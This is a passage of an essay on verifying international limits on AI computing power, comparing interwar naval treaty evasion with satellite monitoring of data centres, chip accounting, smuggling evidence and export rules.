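Germany could not have hidden much more tonnage than it did. *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* had begun as 10,000-ton armoured ships, and Raeder agreed at Nuremberg that any foreign expert who sighted one would see that it had grown to 26,000 tons. In November 1935 the German naval attaché in London told the British Admiralty that each ship would displace 26,000 tons (Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025)), which understated the true figure by 5,300 tons.

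### How an accident protected a secret

Japan's accidents at sea were public, and they misled foreign observers about *Mogami*. In March 1934 the new torpedo boat *Tomozuru* capsized in a storm because it was top-heavy. After the failures of 1935, many foreigners correctly decided that Japanese designers routinely put too many guns on too small a hull, but they assumed that Japan could fix the problem only by removing guns. In September 1938 a British naval writer reported that all six *Mogami*-class cruisers had lost a turret to make them stable (Papers Past's *Unfit for the Sea?*). The class actually had four ships, and Japan was preparing to give them bigger guns.

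In April 1940 the American attaché in Tokyo reported correctly that the class now carried ten 8-inch guns and that Japan had planned the change from the beginning. Observers had sighted two of the ships with the new guns. The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance rejected the report because it believed the design could not bear the weight of the turrets. That reasoning would have been sound for a ship of 8,500 tons, but the actual ship was about 50 percent heavier.

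American intelligence corrected its mistake only after the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when the US Navy photographed the burning wreck of *Mikuma*, one of the four cruisers. According to Pyke, these photographs were enough to estimate the class's displacement accurately. He thinks the Americans would probably have judged the class correctly before the war if Japan's original design had been less flawed.

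### *Yamato* and *Musashi*

Japan laid down the battleship *Yamato* at Kure in 1937 and its sister *Musashi* at Nagasaki in 1938, after the treaties had stopped limiting the size of its ships. The two are still a good test of outside observation, because Japan tried harder to hide them than any other ships and its rivals badly wanted to know about them. At 64,000 tons they were the largest battleships ever built, and their 18.1-inch guns were the largest ever mounted on a warship.

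The navy began hiding the ships before it started building them. Besides putting the fictitious destroyers in its budget, it officially designated the 46-centimetre main guns as 40-centimetre (15.9-inch) guns. At Kure it put high fences around the building slip and covered the harbour-side windows of passing trains. Nagasaki was harder to screen, so the navy hung large curtains around the yard and built a two-storey warehouse to block the view from the American consulate. It barred foreign officers from both yards and told few of its own people the specifications. The first Westerner to visit either ship was the German naval attaché, an ally, in October 1942.

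Pyke traces what outsiders made of this.

| Date | Observer | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January 1938 | Foreign attachés in Tokyo, polled by the American attaché | Two ships, considerably over 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns |
| January 1939 | British assistant attaché | At Nagasaki, a hull over 720 feet long |
| October 1939 | American attaché | Eight ships, 40,000 to 43,000 tons, twelve 16-inch guns |
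| December 1944 | US Office of Naval Intelligence, on *Yamato* | 45,000 tons, nine 16-inch guns |
| True figures | | Four ships begun, two finished as battleships; 64,000 tons, 839 feet, nine 18.1-inch guns |

The British officer was the most resourceful in making his estimate. Screens hid the hull, but he could see the welders' lights through them and judged the ship's length from how far apart the lights were. He also learned that the yard had enlarged and strengthened the slip, and concluded that the ship was "extra large and heavy". Workmen had sworn an oath of secrecy, and if one fell ill, the yard kept his job open instead of bringing in a replacement.

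His length was at most 14 per cent short, since he gave 720 feet as a minimum. An error in length produces a larger error in weight, because the weight of ships with the same proportions varies with the cube of their length. If *Musashi* had been 720 feet long with the same proportions, it would have weighed 64,000 × (720/839)³, or about 40,000 tons. The American estimate that October started at the same figure. Nobody seems to have recorded how the attaché arrived at it, but scaling up from the length would have given the same result.

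The Americans misjudged the guns for a different reason. Their own newest designs were moving towards twelve 16-inch guns, and they expected Japan to do the same. Pratt, a popular writer on naval affairs, declared it technically impossible to build a turret for several 18-inch guns.

Japan's secrecy about its new battleships revealed that they were unusual. In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Tokyo to disclose its building plans, and a Japanese official replied that he saw no reason to change naval policy (Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers*). In June 1939 Hanson Baldwin of the *New York Times*, who opposed building giant American battleships, asked the Japanese navy to say that it was not building any of 45,000 tons or more. The ministry would neither confirm nor deny it. On another occasion a spokesman denied that Japan was building ships "of 40,000 or 45,000 tons".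 This was true because the ships were larger, and one of the admirals present could not suppress a smile. These refusals made the Americans more suspicious that the ships exceeded 35,000 tons.

However, they did not know by how much. Japan was by then closing every naval yard to foreigners, so a screen around a slip was poor evidence that a ship would displace 64,000 tons rather than 45,000. The secrecy also encouraged false alarms. The attaché's figure of eight battleships was twice the number Japan ever began. Several "reliable" reports described a class of Japanese cruisers of about 17,000 tons with 11-inch guns, and an informant at Yokosuka dockyard gave the British a sketch of one. Japan had never designed such a ship. Pyke writes that the United States ordered six large cruisers of the *Alaska* class to meet the threat, and that Japan then learned of them and ordered six of its own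 in reply, which it never laid down.

In October 1939, the Americans underestimated the weight of *Yamato* and *Musashi* by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6. An error of that size across a rival's whole stock of AI chips would almost wipe out a 5:3 advantage, which is a factor of 1.67. The governments would be unable to say who was ahead, even if they knew where every large data centre was.

### What the missing tons were worth

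The overweight cruisers changed the balance very little. The eight ships of the *Myōkō* and *Mogami* classes together weighed about 17,000 tons more than Japan had declared, less than the weight of two cruisers of the legal maximum size. The new guns mattered more. Naval Gazing (2019) gives the London treaty's limits on heavy cruisers as 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Four re-gunned *Mogami*s would have brought Japan to 16, or 89 per cent of the American number instead of 67. Japan fitted the new guns only after leaving the treaties, but it had prepared to do so while they were in force.

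Germany also stayed within the agreed ratio, despite its false figures. Britain had allowed it 35 per cent of British tonnage, which Raeder's lawyer told the court was 183,750 tons of capital ships. The four new battleships at their true weights, plus about 34,000 tons for three older armoured ships, came to 180,000 tons. Raeder was therefore right that Germany stayed within its total until the war. But it had broken the limit on individual ships and the duty to declare their tonnage honestly, and Britain faced two battleships that were much tougher than it had reason to expect.

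Japan concealed much more tonnage in the battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi*. If the 1922 limits had still applied and Japan had passed off each ship as 35,000 tons, little more than half its real weight, the extra 58,000 tons would have taken its battle fleet from 60 per cent of the American limit to 71 per cent. Japan had sought 70 per cent at Washington and failed to get it.

Japan gained almost nothing from the two battleships, which sat idle through the decisive years of the war. Pyke therefore calls the intelligence failure irrelevant, and adds that American designers cared mainly about speed because they wanted battleships that could keep up with aircraft carriers. He is right about the outcome, but the Americans could not have known it in 1939, when most navies still expected battleships to decide a war at sea. *Yamato*'s guns could reach 45,000 yards, against 42,000 for the best American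 ones. The US Navy worked out the true size of *Yamato*'s guns sometime between December 1944 and 7 April 1945, the day its aircraft sank the ship.

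## What can be seen of a data centre from outside

A large AI data centre is the nearest counterpart to a naval shipyard. It stands on a known site, needs heavy equipment outdoors and takes time to build, although the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Japan hid the battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi* from passing trains and from a consulate's windows, but anyone can now buy a satellite image of a data centre sharp enough to count the fans on its cooling units. An outsider can estimate from the outdoor equipment how much electricity the site can use, and then roughly how many AI chips it holds.

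### The visible signs

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute compiles its public database of large AI data centres. Three features together distinguish such a site from a warehouse or a factory. Cooling units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof, rows of backup diesel generators stand beside it, and a substation connects it to the grid. Chinese operators often put the substation in a separate building, but the cables are still visible.

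Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel is ten metres across, show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Counting the cooling fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

Satellite images can expose a false progress report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100-megawatt site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 its builder, Khazna, reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, but the site clearly could not open in the third quarter of 2025, as originally planned.

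Permits provide figures that images cannot. American operators normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though the largest sites increasingly install less backup than that.

Outsiders caught xAI exceeding its permit at Colossus, a data centre it built in Memphis. The company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The check worked because turbines stand outdoors and the rule limited their number.

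Grid connections also helped in estimating the same site's power capacity. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation. Another looked about the same size, which suggested a further 150 megawatts, and the utility's announcements gave the same figure. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged much more widely, from 200 to 500 megawatts.

A finished building may still be empty, so observers also look for signs of operation. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises infrared satellite images, at 3.5-metre resolution, that would show when a site's cooling starts up. SatVu says one such image of an American site distinguishes the active parts from the dormant ones. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the site was a cryptocurrency mine. Heat is good evidence that a building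 is using power, but a rival would need other evidence to show that the power goes to AI chips.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's power mainly from its cooling equipment. The institute compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the type of unit, the number of fans and their diameter predict how much heat it can remove. It then calculates

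IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment itself can draw. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The whole site can draw more than its IT power, usually by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4.

One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates the towers' total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The water circulation rate listed in a permit implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

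Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Judging by product specifications, its cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of that estimate. This comparison makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had tuned it partly on the same data. Misidentifying equipment can cause a larger error than miscounting fans. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

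Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, gives the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses, has 824 megawatts of power and the computing capacity of 1,019,000 Nvidia H100s. If its chips are Nvidia B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, it has about 408,000 of them, and each accounts for 2 kilowatts. At that rate, one gigawatt, or a million kilowatts, supports 500,000 chips. The table changes one assumption at a time.

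| Assumption | Chips |
|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt of IT power, 2 kilowatts per chip | 500,000 |
| IT power wrong by a factor of 1.4 | 357,000 to 700,000 |
| The gigawatt is the whole site's power, not IT power | 357,000 to 417,000 |
| Older chips that need 1.5 kilowatts each | 667,000 |
| Only 76 per cent of the racks hold servers | 380,000 |

A Chinese data-centre district that includes a large Huawei site has a reported occupancy of 76 per cent. The calculated number of chips falls to 271,000 if IT power is lower than estimated and a quarter of the racks are empty, and rises to 933,000 if IT power is higher and the chips are older. Each extreme requires several errors in the same direction, so the likely range is narrower.

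Even an exact count of chips would not show how fast they are. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, has 26 per cent more power than Abilene but 20 per cent less computing capacity. On Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt of chips like Abilene's has the computing capacity of about 1.2 million H100s, while a gigawatt of the Huawei chips now common in China has that of less than half a million. An observer who mistook one type for the other would be wrong by a factor of 2.6, a larger error than any single assumption in the table could cause. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time, so its estimates from images also depend on sales records.

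In November 2025 Epoch AI's database held an estimated 15 per cent of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes. By 3 December 2026 the share was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79. The current edition covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Most of the remaining compute is probably missing because Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites first, leaves out most that opened before 2024, and often misses those below 100 megawatts, rather than because it is hidden. But a government that wanted to confirm a rival's total would need more complete coverage.

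### The United States and China

Epoch AI had six estimates of the power of each building at Abilene, some from published reports and others from the cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. American disclosure has gaps because state and local rules vary, but an analyst can often check an image against a document.

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) had to rely mostly on images to examine three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The northern zone had few cooling towers, so they concluded that it probably held no powerful AI chips. Four buildings elsewhere had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power. Vapour above one cooling tower suggested that it was running. In another image, the fans had coloured "ghosts",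 which appear when the blades move.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses images to date the construction. Builders began clearing the land on 8 October 2023, the first AI building was running by June 2025, and three were running by August 2026. Local officials had also announced that the fourth building completed a required filing in September, so Chinese paperwork is at least partly open to foreigners.

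Cottier and Bye estimate that the three buildings hold chips worth 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000, so the true figure could be less than half the central estimate or 1.7 times as large. That range is too wide to confirm a 5:3 ratio. Independent errors would partly cancel over many sites, but an error in the speed of Huawei's main chip would not cancel, because it would affect every site that used the chip.

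The estimate is still good enough to show which country has the bigger sites. In November Cottier and Bye put Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, at about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100s, or 18 times Horinger's capacity.

China remains thinly covered. Only three of the 86 sites in an earlier edition of the database were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building. There are many other buildings to search, since *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) counts 633 large and hyperscale data centres in China in 2023, though most of them may not hold AI chips.

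Plans are harder to see than buildings. The AI company DeepSeek reportedly intends to use a one-gigawatt site at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, from late 2027 or early 2028. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* attributes this to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the chip order. In the United States, a project of that size would probably be visible in permit applications.

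Chinese analysts can read those American applications, while Americans have far fewer Chinese ones to read. In the 1920s, Japan's open budget gave the Americans the same kind of advantage. A compute treaty could narrow the gap by requiring both countries to publish the same filings for every large site.

### How small a site can hide

Nobody is trying to hide most of the sites in Epoch AI's database. But a party that wanted to break a cap would consider satellites when choosing its building, starting with the building's size. *How to Catch a GPU* compares what stands outside facilities of different sizes.

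| Capacity in H100s | Power | Visible cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers or chiller plant | Very, for a building of some 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small outdoor condensers beside a 12-metre container | Like many ordinary commercial buildings |

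Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building stands out. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, few enough for analysts to examine one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts, but those near that threshold are hard to pick out by power use because millions of ordinary businesses draw similar amounts.

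The 10-megawatt threshold is based on one small test. A program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that detects data centres in satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Larger sites can also be inconspicuous. Amazon's standard data-centre building has no obvious fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space, but a state that wanted secrecy could accept the inefficiency.

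*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips. A cluster of that many H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They add that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more, so a military could power a secret site without using the public grid.

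How much such a site matters depends on the cap. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, would take about 28 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. It would need nearly four months to reach 10^26 and more than three years to reach 10^27. Outside observation therefore helps somewhat in enforcing a cap of 10^27 on each run, but hardly helps in enforcing one of 10^24.

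A data centre small enough to escape notice can also hold more computing power each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves 1.6-fold annually. At that rate, a 10-megawatt building that holds the equivalent of 10,000 H100s today could hold the equivalent of about 26,000 in two years if it were refitted with new chips.

One proposed hiding place is the seabed, where the water would carry away the heat. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered a submerged cluster of 100,000 H100s drawing about 150 megawatts. They judged that infrared images would probably not reveal it outside shallow, calm water. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a severe problem. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 chips, was unexpectedly interrupted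 419 times in 54 days. Technicians also often have to unplug and clean network parts by hand.

An underwater site would be easiest to detect during construction. The steel hulls would probably come from a few large shipyards, and only about 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. Commercial cable-laying ships carry transponders that anyone can track. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely. A smelter, for instance, already has a heavy power supply and gives off heat, so a data hall inside one might not change how it looks from above.

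Because of these gaps, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement. Its six main methods include monitoring devices attached to the chips, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. National intelligence is the only one of the six that a state might use without the other side's consent, and the paper calls its effectiveness unclear.

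### One run in many buildings

Developers can divide a large training run among several sites instead of using one large building, so a search for large buildings could miss it. In a common arrangement, each site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites exchange the adjustments they have calculated and apply the average, so the copies stay identical.

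This requires a very fast connection. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each adjustment takes two bytes. Each site then sends 2 terabytes per exchange, and if the sites exchange after every ten-second step, each must send 1,600 gigabits per second. Researchers have reduced the traffic by letting each site train on its own for many steps between exchanges. With one exchange every 100 steps, the average falls to 16 gigabits per second. The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so a developer may need more computation to get an equally good model.

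Google has already trained a frontier model, Gemini Ultra, across several data centres. It used groups of 4,096 chips that exchanged data at every training step. Google did not give the number of groups, but Scher and Thiergart cite outside estimates of 12 to 19, or roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips. The run shows that a frontier model does not have to be trained in one building. It is weaker evidence that a state could do the same in secret, because Google had fast private links between its buildings and no reason to hide them.

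China opened a network in December 2025 that links 40 cities and supposedly achieves 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post. This general claim does not establish how much efficiency a frontier training run would lose on the network. Scher and Thiergart use a much larger penalty. In their hypothetical, a state divides a run on 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000, at 30 per cent extra cost. They assume that figure rather than measure it, but argue that a government determined to cheat could afford it.

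Together the 20 sites would need 120 megawatts, but each would need only about 6, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect. Using so many sites would still carry some risk of discovery. If a rival had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each site, it would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. At 3 per cent each, the chance would be 46 per cent. More sites also mean more technicians who might talk.

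But finding one site would not reveal the training run. The rival would have a picture of a 6-megawatt building with 5,000 chips, far too few to suggest a project of 100,000, and the owner could say it served a university or a bank. To connect the site with the other 19, the rival would need intercepted traffic, an informant or records of where the chips had gone. Scher and Thiergart would therefore monitor construction but put more effort into tracking the chips, starting at the factory.

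## Counting chips that can be smuggled or rented

A state can hide a data centre almost anywhere with enough electricity, but very few factories can make the chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. All except Huawei rely mainly on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to supply data quickly. Most of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Only ASML in the Netherlands sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, as Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) notes, so their makers have good reason to track them. A government that could see these companies' records could count nearly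 every AI chip made outside China before it reached a customer.

### The balance of chips

The parties to a compute cap could then look for hidden chips by subtraction:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips declared − chips retired

Declared chips are those a party has reported, and retired chips are those that have worn out or that their owners have destroyed. Subtracting both from the number of chips made leaves a remainder that is small compared with these numbers, so a modest error in any of them can be larger than the remainder.

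Analysts count in H100-equivalents because chips differ widely in speed. The figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* for the last quarter of 2025 add up to 4.5 million, of which Nvidia shipped 2.96 million. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the world's output would have been about 9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 and 26 million in the year to September.

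An estimate for one supplier fits this projection. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter. That is 22 per cent of 9 million, the same share Google had at the end of 2025.

On these figures, the Stargate Abilene site in Texas holds about 4 per cent of a year's world output, with capacity equal to 1,019,000 H100s. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, that many H100s could perform nearly 8 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. That is nearly eight times the loosest training limit among the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, which is 10^27 operations.

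The ledger below is hypothetical, except for the number of chips made. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total above 15 million in January. If that figure covered all of 2025, output since then has brought the total to about 37 million.

| Term | Millions of H100-equivalents | Assumed error |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 37 | ± 1.85 (5 per cent) |
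| Declared | 35 | ± 0.35 (1 per cent) |
| Retired | 1 | ± 0.5 (50 per cent) |
| Unaccounted | 1 | ± 1.9 |

If the three errors are independent, they combine to √(1.85² + 0.35² + 0.5²) million, or about 1.9 million chips. There might be no hidden chips, or there might be 2.9 million, about twice the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. To reduce the combined error to the size of Abilene, the parties would have to know production to within about 2 per cent.

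Outsiders can only estimate how many chips have been sold. Most designers do not disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI works from Nvidia's and AMD's published revenue and describes its figures as estimates, "often with significant uncertainty". The manufacturers know exactly how many chips they have shipped. If they shared their shipment records, the largest error in the count would nearly disappear, at least for chips made outside China.

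Retirements matter little for now because most of the chips in the stock are new. Under a cap that slowed production, old chips would make up a larger share of the total, and a party would gain more by falsely claiming to have scrapped them.

Even good records would not help much to enforce a very low limit. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, about 0.04 per cent of a year's chip output, can reach 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day.

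### Evidence of smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but traders have repeatedly evaded the restrictions. Their success gives some indication of how well anyone could track chips under a cap.

Importing and exporting countries record the same trade separately, so a gap between their customs records can suggest smuggling. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A smuggler has more reason to deceive customs officers in Malaysia than in China, where nobody enforces American export law. The gap does not prove smuggling, because legitimate trade can also produce one, for instance if servers travel through Singapore and only China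 records that they came from Malaysia.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combines Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government and corporate records to map likely routes for chips. The map includes purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the owners behind a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

That company is presumably Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, which left 50,000 unaccounted for. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but did not say how many were there. Nvidia said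 it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

If the 50,000 chips were as fast as H100s, they could together perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days. The dispute over them concerns one customer of an American company, and the company had its own sales records and could send people to look. A rival government checking compliance with a treaty would have no such records and could not send anyone.

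Electricity use provides another check. A Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro. Grunewald calculates that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. Comparing the two figures would have shown that the servers had probably gone elsewhere. Prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder with smuggling in March 2026. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty.

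Researchers have also found "fingerprints" of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). These traces might show what kind of chip a developer used, but the developer could have rented it legally abroad.

Estimates of the total vary widely. Two people told reporters that a Megaspeed executive had helped to arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, though Grunewald cannot say how many of them Megaspeed had bought. *No Red Flags*, by the industry analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The table converts each estimate to a number of chips, assuming about $33,000 or 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip.

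| Source | What it measures | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald, on Megaspeed | Chips missing from Nvidia's first audit | 50,000 |
| Juniewicz | $3.2 billion gap in customs records | 100,000 |
| Grunewald, on the executive | Shipments through Chinese companies | 240,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues | 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips | 750,000 to 1 million |

The smaller figures cover single companies or routes, so they do not contradict the largest. They may also overlap, so adding them up would not give a reliable total.

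Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long insisted that there was no evidence of smuggling. PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Huang also said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. The testimony is weaker evidence than the customs figures and audits, but it means the main seller no longer disputes that smuggling happens.

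### Chips made in China

Chips that China makes for itself never cross a border, so no foreign customs office records them. Voronoi gives Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 as 132,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 per cent of its total. An outsider who wanted to check that figure could try to work forwards from the factory:

working chips = wafers processed × chips per wafer × yield

A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory prints many chips, and the yield is the share of those chips that work. Foreign suppliers know how many lithography machines they have sold to China, which helps to estimate the maximum number of wafers it can process. But they can't see the yield. A hypothetical factory that processes 10,000 wafers a month, with 60 large chips on each, makes 180,000 working chips a month at a yield of 30 per cent and 360,000 at 60 per cent.

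Forecasts are even less certain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates the American lead in compute over Chinese firms if the United States enforced strict controls. By 2030 the lead would be 17-fold if China's chip industry grew slowly and 5-fold if it grew quickly, so China's total could differ by a factor of 3.4. A count of chips already made should be more accurate than a forecast, but a 5:3 agreement could tolerate an error of only a factor of 1.67, the ratio between the two limits. If the controls succeed, China's own chips will make up more of its total, so errors in counting them will matter more.

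### Checking where a chip is

Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server could help to prove where the chip is. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip must be within 100 × *t* kilometres of the server. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

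A slow reply proves little, since a busy network also causes delay. A chip that is switched off sends no reply, so the owner would have to explain every missing reply. The check also fails if someone extracts the secret key and puts it in another device near the server. Baker and colleagues consider security features like these a promising way to verify an agreement and note that some versions are already common. But they warn of unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers, and say that parties might have to replace insecure chips.

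No American law yet requires location checks. Senate proposals would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built a location check, but as optional software that a smuggler would not install. Under a treaty, China would also have to trust American-designed chips to report from its data centres, and the United States would have to trust the location data from Huawei's chips.

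### Ships built for others

A chip in Malaysia can pass every location check while training a model for a company in Beijing. A foreign navy could not use a battleship remotely, because it had to put a crew aboard. But the 1922 treaty did have to deal with shipyards that built for foreign customers. Five of its articles, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, cover ships that might change hands or change use.

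| Article | Rule for ships | Possible rule for compute |
|---|---|---|
| XIV | No peacetime preparation of merchant ships for guns, except stiffening decks | No equipping of ordinary data centres for large training runs |
| XV | Warships built for outsiders must obey the treaty's limits | Clusters built for outsiders must obey the cap |
| XVI | Builders must declare such ships | Suppliers must declare such clusters |
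| XVII | A signatory at war may not use undelivered foreign ships | A host may not take over chips that foreigners rent |
| XVIII | No gift, sale or other transfer of warships to a foreign navy | No transfer of chips that evades the cap |

Article XV closed a loophole in the treaty's gun limit. The displacement limit already covered every capital ship built in a signatory's yards, but the 16-inch limit on guns covered only the signatories' own ships. Without Article XV, a British yard could have built a battleship with 18-inch guns for a country outside the treaty. Article XVII dealt with seizures like Britain's in August 1914, when it took two battleships that its yards had built for the Ottoman Empire. A country that hosts foreign companies' chips could likewise seize them in a crisis, without needing to move them.

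Article XIV is the hardest to copy. Stiffened decks were a visible sign that a merchant ship might later carry guns. In a data centre that serves customers, the nearest equivalent might be the very fast network that large training runs need, but running large models for customers can also require fast links between chips.

Article XVIII is the closest the treaty comes to a ban on renting. It covers "any mode of transfer", which would probably have included leasing a battleship. But it applies only when the ship may join a foreign navy. When a company rents computing power, the chips don't move or change owners.

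### The 2026 rule on remote access

American export law long had the same gap. The Commerce Department advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore legally rent one in Singapore.

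The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this exemption in November 2026. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in China or certain other countries. According to ABC News, overseas data centres that serve such companies must also identify their end users.

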